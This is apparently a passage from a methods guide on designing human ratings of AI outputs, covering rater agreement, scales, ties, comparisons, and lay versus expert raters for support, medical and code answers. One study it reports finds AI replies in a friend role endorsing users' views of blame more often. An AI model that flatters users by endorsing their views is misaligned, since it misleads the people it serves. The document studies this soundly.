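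Inattention could also explain a score of 10 for a polite greeting, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. The practical advice for study designers is similar either way, because asking people to score greetings on a 100-point scale wastes their attention and adds noise.

Researchers tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

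But PluriHarms never gave raters the same prompt twice, so their scores might have changed just as much on an identical prompt. The average scores for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that the wording shifted scores in one direction. For two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22.2 per cent of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points. Those changes nearly cancelled out, as random error would. To measure the effect of wording, a study should therefore repeat some items exactly, reword others, and count only the additional inconsistency on the reworded ones.

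### When raters read the question differently

If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass any test that repeats the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that both express genuine preferences, but about different constructs.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated AI-generated responses, and the ICC for a single rater was 0.269. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means less agreement than expected by chance. The researchers traced the disagreement to different clinical frameworks and different views of what an AI system should do at all, rather than to careless use of a shared standard. Averaging the three experts' scores might therefore produce a position that none of them holds.

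Exam designers use a method called differential item functioning to find questions that probably measure something besides the ability they wanted to test. They compare people from two groups who did equally well on the exam as a whole and look for questions on which one group did better. A researcher can similarly check whether two groups of raters diverge on particular outputs, after allowing for one group being harsher in general.

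Suppose engineers and counsellors score 20 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers are thorough but cold, and the other ten are warm but thin. The average scores are:

| | Thorough but cold | Warm but thin | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Counsellors | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The counsellors are one point harsher overall. If that were the only difference, they would have given the thorough answers 4.5 and the warm ones 2.5. In fact they scored the thorough answers 1.5 points lower than this and the warm ones 1.5 points higher. A model of the ratings needs a separate term for this:

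rating = level of the output + severity of the rater + group difference on this output + random error

The third term is zero for every output if the groups differ only in severity. Here it isn't, and having the same people rate the outputs again wouldn't have revealed that, because every engineer and counsellor might give exactly the same scores each time.

The method only works if the researcher knows enough about the raters to group them and has several outputs of each kind. It can show that groups differ, but not why. The counsellors may define "helpful" differently from the engineers, or they may share the engineers' definition but think that a cold answer helps nobody. The best way to find out is to ask a few raters to explain their scores aloud. The method also can't detect a misreading that all the raters share.

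Defining "helpful" may not make raters more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "assists the user" is about as open to interpretation as "helpful". A narrower question, such as whether the answer contains everything the person needs to complete the task, leaves less room for interpretation. A second question can cover tone.

### One overall question or several

Separate questions work only if raters can judge the parts separately. The community leaders who scored images of disabled people could not do this consistently. In early trials they struggled to rate how well an image represented their community when it was badly made, and the relevant faults varied from one image to the next. The researchers therefore asked for one overall score. Reliability was also low in the mental-health study, even with separate questions, and the single-rater ICC was below 0.40 on every factor that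 the experts rated.

A single overall question leaves each rater to decide how much accuracy, tone and completeness should count. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall preferences give too little weight to factual errors. Separate questions at least show where raters disagree. In the study of similarity between answers, one overall score would have hidden that the raters largely agreed about form.

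A study can ask raters both for an overall preference and about specific failures. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the AI company Cohere, raters first score each answer from 1 to 5, then can mark common types of failure, and finally say which answer they prefer. An analyst can then see how often raters preferred an answer they had marked as faulty. The overall preference matters most when the purpose is to learn which output people would choose, but catching a particular failure requires a separate question about it. A pilot with repeated items can show whether raters answer that question consistently.

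### Pairs or scores

Raters have different ideas of what deserves a 4 out of 5, but they don't need a common standard for scores to say which of two outputs is better. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, where 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when raters' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on scores from 1 to 5. Part of the gap may come from the coarse scale, since ranking 50 paintings with only five possible scores produces many ties.

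The comparisons also took far more work, since each expert made 3,060 of them but gave only 250 scores. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. Their study used paintings rather than answers or programs, but *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for image captions. Its eight raters agreed more and worked faster when they compared captions than when they scored them.

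Comparisons show which of two answers is better, but not whether it is good enough to use. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to set the scale for the rest. Comparisons are also hard when two outputs fail in different ways. The community leaders could not say consistently whether an image that infantilised a disabled person was worse than one that left out the disability, which is one reason the researchers chose scores.

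Scores and comparisons can also give different results for the same outputs, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's work would suggest. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores for individual answers and, independently, choices between the same answers. In 58 per cent of 500 comparisons, the scores and the choice disagreed about which answer was better or whether the two were equal. That figure includes cases in which one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and the answers in the inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality. But raters also tended to give higher scores to answers packed with information, while they put more weight on accuracy when comparing answers directly.

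The format even affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers from a base model. When people compared the results with a reference answer, the comparison-trained system led the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained system led it by 5.3. When people scored the results instead, the comparison-trained system led by 4 points and the score-trained system by 5. If a study trains and tests with the same format, its results may therefore partly reflect that match.

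Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement between scores and preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their raters scored two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better. The difference between the two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference.

The procedure probably explains much of the contrast with Bansal and colleagues. A rater who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is very unlikely to then prefer the one rated 2. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed the most disputed pairs before calculating the correlation. Asking for both judgements in one sitting produces consistent data, but it doesn't show that either judgement would have been the same if made alone. A researcher who wants to use one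 judgement to check the other should collect them on different days.

Comparing answers revealed differences that the five-point helpfulness scale was too coarse to register. When two answers had the same score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

The two formats worked about equally well for training reward models. Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two answers. A model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0 per cent. One trained on preferences reached 91.5 per cent when it learned only which answer had won, and 92.7 per cent when stronger preferences counted for more. Training on scores and then preferences gave 93.7 per cent. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but the results suggest it's worth keeping the strength of a preference, which developers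 often discard.

### How many points on the scale

Raters can't record small differences on a scale with few points, but a scale with many points encourages them to make distinctions they can't repeat. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six existing tests, with tasks ranging from judging whether two sentences mean the same thing to rating open-ended answers. Each student used all three scales in random order.

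The ICC for the average of all 12 students was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. Averaging over that many raters gives a high ICC on almost any scale. For a single rater, these figures correspond to roughly 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. The mixture of items also raises all of these figures, because some items, such as toxic and harmless texts, are easy to tell apart.

The 0–10 scale appears to be the least reliable, but almost all of the difference comes from the six male students, whose ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale. The ICC for the six women was nearly the same on both scales (0.933 and 0.932). With groups this small, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale unusually could account for the result.

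Li and colleagues focused mainly on model judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people. Agreement between average human and model scores was also highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. But the best scale varied with the task. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and the 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity.

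The students could also give fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so the experiment compared the range of the numbers, not the number of choices, and doesn't show whether five buttons are better than seven. Changing the range made little difference to these raters, so a researcher can reasonably pick a short scale for convenience and put the effort into describing what each point means. In the image study, the researchers chose five points to keep the workload down and said they had not shown this to be the best number.

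Extra points on a rating scale can also help raters feel confident in their choices. Cohere found this when it separated "slightly better" from "much better", although the distinction did not change how its models ranked.

### Whether to allow ties

Much of the disagreement between raters is about when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others, the remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63 per cent of their disagreements, one rater had called a tie and the other had chosen an answer. Where both chose an answer, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. Those pairs are easier than average, since neither rater thought the answers equal, but the raters clearly disagreed less about which answer was better than about how large a difference rules out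 a tie.

Another way to allow for ties is to count how often two raters avoid opposite verdicts. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict only 44.0 per cent of the time but avoided opposite verdicts 90.0 per cent of the time. Both figures need to be compared with the rate expected by chance, which can be high for the second measure. For example, if two raters ignore the outputs, and each calls a tie in 40 per cent of cases and splits the rest evenly, they will give the same verdict 34 per cent of the time and avoid opposite verdicts 82 per cent of the time.

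Wang and colleagues did not allow raters to call two answers equally good, because they wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. Even so, raters' preferences averaged out to zero in 22 per cent of the samples, which the researchers dropped before training. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences and 0.878 after this and the earlier filtering. A forced choice turns some ties into disagreements, and a rater who has no preference will repeat such a choice only half of the time.

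That is less of a problem when several people judge each pair. If 60 per cent of raters lean slightly towards A, forced choices will show it, whereas a tie option might record most of them as indifferent. With only one rater per pair, a forced guess looks the same in the training data as a firm preference. A tie option is safer in that case, or at least a "slightly better" option that lets the analyst find the doubtful choices later.

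If a study allows ties, the analyst has to decide how to handle them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties in Chatbot Arena votes are most common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1 per cent. Discarding ties makes voters look more decisive than they were. If A wins 45 votes, B wins 35 and 20 are ties, A's win rate is 56 per cent without the ties. Cohere counts each tie as half a win, which gives 55 per cent. The difference is small here but grows with the number of ties. Standard reward models can't learn from ties, so Bansal and colleagues removed ties before training on comparisons.

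A "tie" can also mean that two answers are equally good, that they are equally bad, or that the rater can't tell which is better. Arena gives voters a separate "both are bad" option, and Wang and colleagues had one for pairs in which neither answer was valid. Survey researchers have found that answers shift markedly when people may say "don't know", and a "can't judge" button would give raters the same option. Without one, a rater who can't follow either program has to record them as equal or guess.

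## Choosing raters for written answers

A "can't judge" button helps only if raters recognize when they don't know enough to judge an answer, which can be hard because a wrong or one-sided answer can read as smoothly as a good one. To find out what a study would lose by using lay raters, researchers can have lay and expert raters judge the same outputs. The gap between the two groups depends heavily on the question.

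### Emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, made this comparison with AI-generated replies to people in distress. They took posts from Reddit forums for venting and advice and had GPT-5.6 answer each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Raters looked for soothing, which comforts the person; reframing, which offers another way to see the situation; and endorsing, which agrees with the person's view of what went wrong or who is to blame. A reply such as "Your sister was completely out of line, and anyone would be hurt" both soothes and endorses. For each behaviour, raters checked for three features and scored the strength of any they found from 1 to 4.

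Two experts from a university's counselling programme each judged 60 replies. The lay raters, 94 American adults, judged 90 replies, including those 60. Each lay rater read one post and its three replies, so each reply received about three lay ratings.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between single lay raters (ICC) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
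| Agreement between lay average and expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay majority saw the feature when both experts did | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay majority saw no feature when neither expert did | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The first two rows use different kinds of coefficient, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap. But quadratic weighted kappa is usually close to an ICC, so the choice of formula is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.80 versus 0.27. The evidence on endorsing is weaker because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.04 to 0.64 for the experts and from −0.01 to 0.19 for the lay raters.

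The lay raters do better in the third row, which uses a single coefficient. On endorsing, their average agreed with the experts' average about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Averaging removes random error, which makes the lay raters look more reliable in this comparison than they were individually, but they clearly recognized endorsement some of the time, if inconsistently.

A majority of about three lay raters found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked (60 per cent, with a confidence interval from 42 to 75 per cent). Those 30 were probably the clearer instances, since both experts had noticed them. Adding lay raters might not help much. If all instances were equally hard to spot and raters erred independently, a majority of three would find 60 per cent if each rater noticed about 57 per cent, and a majority of 15 such raters would find only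 about 70 per cent.

Lay raters also found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet in nearly 9,000 replies scored by two model judges, the friend endorsed more than the model without a role, and the therapist endorsed less. A study that measured only helpfulness would have missed this difference. Whether it matters depends on the case. Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone may be right if another person has treated them unfairly.

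### Empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and a larger group of crowd workers rate 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The questions covered 21 components of empathic communication, such as validating feelings or encouraging the person to say more. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating.

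Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 components. Three of the 21 are failings, such as dismissing the person's feelings, and a higher rating on those is less generous. Crowd workers were therefore more generous than experts on at least 15 of the other 18.

Crowd workers sometimes read a reply in the opposite way to experts, rather than just scoring it more generously. In 48 per cent of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone goes through. Four crowd workers each read it differently, as validating, encouraging, understanding and dismissive. Kumar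 and colleagues suggest that crowd workers may have given credit for good intentions, or made less effort than the experts.

### Medical answers

Accuracy is the hardest thing for lay raters to judge in medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians assessed 150 answers from GPT-3, a much older model, and classed 56 per cent as high-accuracy and the rest as low-accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay raters judged a selection of these answers mixed with doctors' answers, without knowing which were which. They called 95 per cent of the high-accuracy answers valid, but also 87 per cent of the low-accuracy ones and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers.

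If a developer screened each of the original 150 answers with one such lay verdict, a "valid" verdict would raise the chance that an answer was high-accuracy only from 56 to 58 per cent. A "not valid" verdict would be more informative, lowering the chance to 33 per cent, but lay raters seldom gave it. Raters who called a low-accuracy answer valid weren't necessarily approving dangerous advice, because an answer went into that group even if three physicians answered "maybe" and one answered "yes".

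In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers from three more recent models. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, with ChatGPT scoring highest on accuracy and lowest on potential harm, while the lay ratings were favourable to all three. But the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while the lay raters rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the answer. The models may have been equally easy to understand, so the study can't show that the lay raters missed anything. The lay ratings also added information missing from the physicians' scores, because the ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

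Patients can sometimes see a difference between chatbots' and physicians' replies. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated both kinds of reply to messages from people with cancer. The panel found the chatbot and the physicians similarly trustworthy when the messages asked for general education. When the messages concerned medical decisions, the panel judged the chatbot's replies untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49 per cent of ratings, compared with 7 per cent for the physicians' replies.

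Raters can also agree on which answer is better without agreeing on what is wrong with the other one. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers from physicians and a chatbot to 70 questions about medicines. Evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level each preferred the physicians' answer in at least 97 per cent of cases, and Krippendorff's alpha for their choices was 0.943. Alpha was only 0.486 for whether an answer contained false information. The expert found errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. Since each level supplied one verdict per answer, these differences may reflect the individuals more than their experience. But a study that needed a list of errors would have got a very different list from each evaluator.

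Lay and expert raters agree more readily about the manner of an answer. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists both rated AI-generated answers to mental-health questions as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* likewise finds that patients, clinicians and third parties tend to rate AI-generated answers as expressing at least as much empathy as physicians' answers. A lay panel may therefore be enough for a study of tone, but its ratings can't replace a safety check. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for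 harm.

### Missing an error or valuing something else

When lay raters prefer an answer that experts reject, they may have missed its fault, or they may have seen the fault and cared more about something else. If they missed it, the study needs raters who can find it. If they cared more about something else, more knowledge won't change their preference, and the researcher has to decide whose priorities the study should measure.

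An experiment can test whether lay raters choose a friendlier but less accurate answer because they miss the error or because they care more about friendliness. Suppose 100 lay raters compare an accurate answer about a medicine with a friendlier one that gives the wrong dose, and 70 choose the friendlier answer. A second group of 100 sees the same pair with a pharmacist's note pointing out the wrong dose. If only 15 of them choose the friendlier answer, most of the first group's preference came from missing the error. If 60 still choose it, most raters knowingly preferred friendliness to accuracy. Raters can also infer from the note which answer the researcher wants them to choose, so a third group should see a note about a trivial fault in the friendlier answer instead.

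A simpler test is to ask raters about accuracy directly. In an early example, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly, then produce versions with planted errors. They asked 377 crowd workers and 20 "experts" (people with a master's degree) to compare the answers, and converted the choices into Elo scores. These work like the Bradley–Terry scores described earlier, but use the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

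For answers of about 100 words, crowd workers gave the correct version a score of 1091 and the version with several major errors 1025, which implies that they would choose the correct one only 59 per cent of the time. The experts' scores were 1162 and 892, which implies 83 per cent. Crowd workers also scored the long answers with major errors above correct answers half as long, which got 970. The experts gave those short correct answers 1029, so they ranked them above the long answers with major errors.

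Many crowd workers probably hadn't read the answers carefully. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd gave short answers with major errors almost the same score as short correct ones (955 and 963). The gap should have been larger if the workers had noticed the errors and simply preferred detail. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the scores well either, because the questions needed no special expertise and the planted errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The "experts" weren't specialists in the subjects, so their better results also suggest that care made much of the difference.

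The same reasoning helps interpret the study of emotional support. Chi and colleagues asked lay raters directly whether a reply agreed with the person's view of events, so the raters' own priorities can't easily explain why they missed 40 per cent of the clear instances. Their similar helpfulness ratings are harder to interpret, because some raters may have overlooked the endorsement, while others may have noticed it and thought a friend should take your side.

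### When users are the right judges

If a study asks whether a reply makes someone feel understood, the person who received it is the best authority, so experts are not always the right standard for judging lay raters. In part of the data that Kumar and colleagues used, the people seeking support had rated the replies themselves. On six of the nine components with such ratings, the crowd's ratings agreed with theirs more closely than the experts' did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11.

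The crowd's advantage may come partly from politeness, which Kumar and colleagues note may have led both the crowd and the support-seekers to inflate their ratings. Weighted kappa is lower when two groups differ in their general level of ratings, so two generous groups will agree better than a generous group and a strict one, even if they prefer different replies. An ICC for consistency would show whether the crowd and the support-seekers also rated the same replies highly. Until someone checks this, the result is a good reason not to assume that experts know how a reply feels to the person receiving it, but it is weaker evidence that crowds know.

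Lay raters can also be good at some factual judgements. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that groups of non-experts judged the truthfulness of public statements well by expert standards, and that combining their judgements improved them further. Claims in public debate may be easier for lay raters to check than medical advice about a particular patient.

Lay raters are not necessarily users, though. The people who rated emotional support were reading about strangers' troubles, and the people who rated GPT-3's medical answers were imagining themselves as the patient. Someone who actually has the problem may already know that the advice won't work for them, or may be too upset to read a long reply. A study of user satisfaction should therefore recruit people who need that kind of help and, where possible, let them ask their own questions.

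Researchers should also measure whether raters like an answer separately from whether they would want to use the service. In the study of mental-health questions, participants rated the AI-generated answers more highly, but 74 per cent said they would rather turn to a human therapist than to a language model if they needed support.

### The limits of expertise

Expert raters can agree well on one judgment and poorly on another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged five models' answers to clinical questions. They were fairly reliable in judging whether the answers were correct, with pairs of physicians agreeing 84 per cent of the time and an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed poorly on how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21.

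Raters of long factual answers must also decide how to weigh many qualities at once. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts, mostly computer scientists, compare research reports written by AI systems. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, yet two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55 per cent of the time. The figure is low partly because a tie from one expert and a choice from the other counted as disagreement, and partly because some of the systems were close in quality. But the experts also had different priorities. One expert's preferences mostly followed the reports' relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

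Hwang and colleagues also tested whether deeper expertise changes the ratings. Experts either picked questions in or near their field or wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. On the questions they wrote, they agreed with a model judge more often about which passages were relevant (55 per cent against 43) but less often about overall preference (57 per cent against 65). With only 60 and 75 comparisons, either difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up, experts reviewed relevance judgements on which they and the model had differed. Those working near their field deferred to the model more often than those working on their own questions. A computer scientist isn't equally expert in all of computer science, so a study should match raters to topics and not just to professions.

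Even specialists may disagree on hard items in their own subject. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied this with political texts rather than AI-generated answers. Two specialists judged whether texts concerned climate security, and three others judged whether texts concerned fiscal policy. For each topic, the researchers chose the ten texts on which 13 language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

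| Agreement between | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students in political science | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| Specialists and crowd workers | 68% | 66% |

For a yes-or-no question, 60 per cent agreement is not much better than chance if the verdicts split evenly. Although the sample is small and deliberately extreme, the specialists were clearly more consistent than the crowd on the easy texts but not on the hard ones. They also agreed with one another no more than the doctoral students did, who had no special knowledge of either topic. Paying for more expertise may not settle a case when the text or the rule for classifying it is unclear.

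Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find such cases. Researchers studying AI-generated answers could do the same, assigning one expert to most answers and several to those on which the models disagree. They should also send the experts a random sample of the answers on which the models agree, because models can make the same mistake.

Experts may not be able to pass on their standards by writing them down. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals. Giving the model the experts' descriptions of their criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on considerations they couldn't put into words, or they may have rationalised their scores, since they described their criteria only after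 scoring. The model may also have used the descriptions poorly, so written criteria might still help human raters.

Expert raters can also be prejudiced about the source of an answer. In Shekar and colleagues' study, three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Ratings from six other physicians who didn't know the source showed no significant difference.

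### A rule for matching raters to constructs

The choice of raters should depend on what would settle a disagreement about the quality being rated. If a fact would settle it, the raters should be people who can check that fact. If the user's own experience would settle it, they should be users. If a professional standard would settle it, they should be several people who work to that standard and have been told which version of it to apply. If nothing would settle it, researchers should report how opinions divide instead of treating the majority as correct.

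| What the study asks | Suitable raters | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer feel clear or supportive? | People with the need it addresses | Use their own questions where possible |
| Which answer would users choose? | Users | Don't report the result as correctness |
| Is there an error that anyone could check? | Lay raters with enough time | Plant some errors to see whether raters find them |
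| Is a specialist claim correct? | Experts in that topic | Hide whether AI wrote the answer |
| Does the answer meet a professional standard? | Several experts | State the standard and report disagreements |

"Helpfulness" usually spans several rows of this table, so a study may need two panels. Users can judge whether a medical answer was clear and whether they would act on it, and physicians can judge whether acting on it would be safe. Researchers should report the two panels' ratings separately, because an answer that recommends a dangerous dose could still average well if users liked its tone. The same applies to code, since only developers can see some faults.

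A researcher who is unsure whether lay raters can do a job can run a pilot with known errors and count how many the raters find. With 30 errors, the result is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way; the 60 per cent figure for endorsement was also based on 30 instances. Reducing the uncertainty to ten points takes about 90 errors.

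## Choosing raters for code

Researchers can often measure how many errors raters miss in code without planting any, because checks that don't depend on the raters supply ground truth. Tests show whether a program gives the right results, and counting processor instructions shows how much work it makes the computer do. A static analyser, which scans code without running it, flags many security holes. Other qualities, such as readability, have no such check, so researchers can only ask developers and see how far they agree.

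### Correctness, efficiency and security

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used all three checks to score human raters. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains pairs of programs in which one is demonstrably better. For correctness, they paired a human-written solution with an AI-generated one that had failed tests. For efficiency, they paired a faster correct solution with a slower one. For security, they paired a program in which an analyser had found a vulnerability with a version repaired by GPT-4o, and reran the analyser to confirm the repair.

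Eighteen developers judged the pairs, three to each pair. Two thirds of them had computer science degrees, and 95 per cent had programmed for more than two years. They spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, 6.8 when judging correctness and about 9 when judging either of the other two properties. Three developers therefore spent a combined 23.4 minutes per pair, which Liu and colleagues priced at US$6.10 using California's minimum wage.

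The majority verdict scored 84.9 per cent for correctness, 74.9 per cent for efficiency and 59.7 per cent for security. These scores count a tie as half right, which matters most for security, where the developers called 73.9 per cent of the pairs equally secure. Half of 73.9 is about 37, so they picked the safer program outright in only 22.7 per cent of pairs. The published ranges for uncertain answers allow the same calculation for the other two properties:

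| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 660 | 352 | 207 |
| Majority picked the better program | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| Majority verdict was a tie | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Majority picked the worse program | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |
| Score, with a tie counted as half | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |

The developers usually saw no difference in security between a vulnerable program and a safer one. When they did choose, they picked the safer program in about 47 of 54 pairs (87 per cent). They seldom called a tie on efficiency, but they chose the slower program in a fifth of the pairs. Forcing them to choose would have made the security ties indistinguishable from real preferences.

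The vulnerabilities were detectable. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested scored 99.5 per cent on security, though the look of GPT-4o's repairs may have helped it. The best models also beat the developers on efficiency, with 81.2 per cent, but trailed them on correctness, with 68.9 per cent. The correctness gap dates from 2024, and developers may not have the same lead over newer models.

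The developers also compared pairs of AI-generated programs for another 309 tasks, choosing the program they would use or skipping the pair if the two were tied. Liu and colleagues kept only the 145 pairs (47 per cent) on which the three developers' choices didn't conflict. Three people tossing coins would all agree on 25 per cent of pairs. If each of them also skipped a fifth of the pairs, and skips didn't count as conflicts, they would avoid conflict on about 42 per cent. The developers may therefore have agreed only a little more than chance would produce, even though the researchers had picked the two most different programs out of eight for each task. A model's score on these 145 pairs measures how well it predicts undisputed preferences, which are probably easier to predict than the rest.

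### Why confidence did not track accuracy

The developers reported very high confidence in 31.8 per cent of their correctness judgements, 19.2 per cent of their security judgements and 11.3 per cent of their efficiency judgements, and high confidence in all the others. So they were more confident about security than about efficiency, although they scored 15 points lower on security.

The likely reason is that confidence depends on what a rater has noticed. A developer can check correctness by running a program on an example, and the right result is a good reason for confidence. With security, a developer often feels confident because they have read both programs and found nothing wrong. But they can find nothing wrong either because the programs are safe or because they don't know what to look for. Suppose one of two programs looks up a customer's record by inserting a visitor's text directly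 into a database command, which lets an attacker add a command of their own. A developer who has never heard of this attack sees that both programs find the customer and confidently calls them equal.

The answer scale may also have hidden some doubt. The results list only low, high and very high confidence. If those were the only options, developers who felt moderately sure had to overstate or understate their confidence.

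Liu and colleagues report confidence only by category, so their figures don't show whether a developer was more accurate on the pairs they felt surer about. A researcher can check this using pairs with ground truth. Suppose a rater gets 45 right out of 50 pairs they are very sure about, and 30 right out of 50 they are less sure about. The researcher can then send the less certain verdicts to a second rater. If the counts are 40 and 39 instead, the rater's confidence barely predicts their accuracy, and giving more weight to confident votes wouldn't help. The researcher has to check each property separately, because a rater whose confidence predicts their accuracy on correctness may still be unaware of the security problems they miss.

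### Grading whole programs

Most of the correctness pairs in CodePrefBench came from short exercises with a clear right answer. Raters agree much less about larger programs, which have several merits and faults at once. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) had 28 students, from third-year undergraduates to doctoral students, grade first-year Java assignments. Most of them had never graded before. The programs were predator-and-prey simulations written by other students, and the study involved no AI. The raters worked in seven groups of four, and each group graded its own set of 40 programs using the course's rubric and letter grades from F to A++.

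The second half of each set contained a copy of one program from the first half. The last column of this table shows how far the average rater's grade for that program moved, counting a change from B to B+ as one step.

| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Change on regrading (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| Elegance | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
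| Documentation | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.57 |

AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered scales. It differs from alpha here because only about a tenth of the grades were below B−, so raters often gave similar grades regardless of the program. The near-zero alphas for readability and documentation mean that those grades hardly distinguished one program from another.

Raters agreed with each other most about correctness, but their own grades for correctness also changed the most. These results are compatible because alpha compares disagreement with the overall spread of grades. Some programs didn't compile and got an F for correctness, which widened the spread and made part of the ranking easy. In the group that agreed best, with an alpha of 0.45, all four raters gave the same correctness grade to only two of the 40 programs. A computer could have identified both, since one was the course's template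 with no student work in it and the other failed to compile or crashed when it started.

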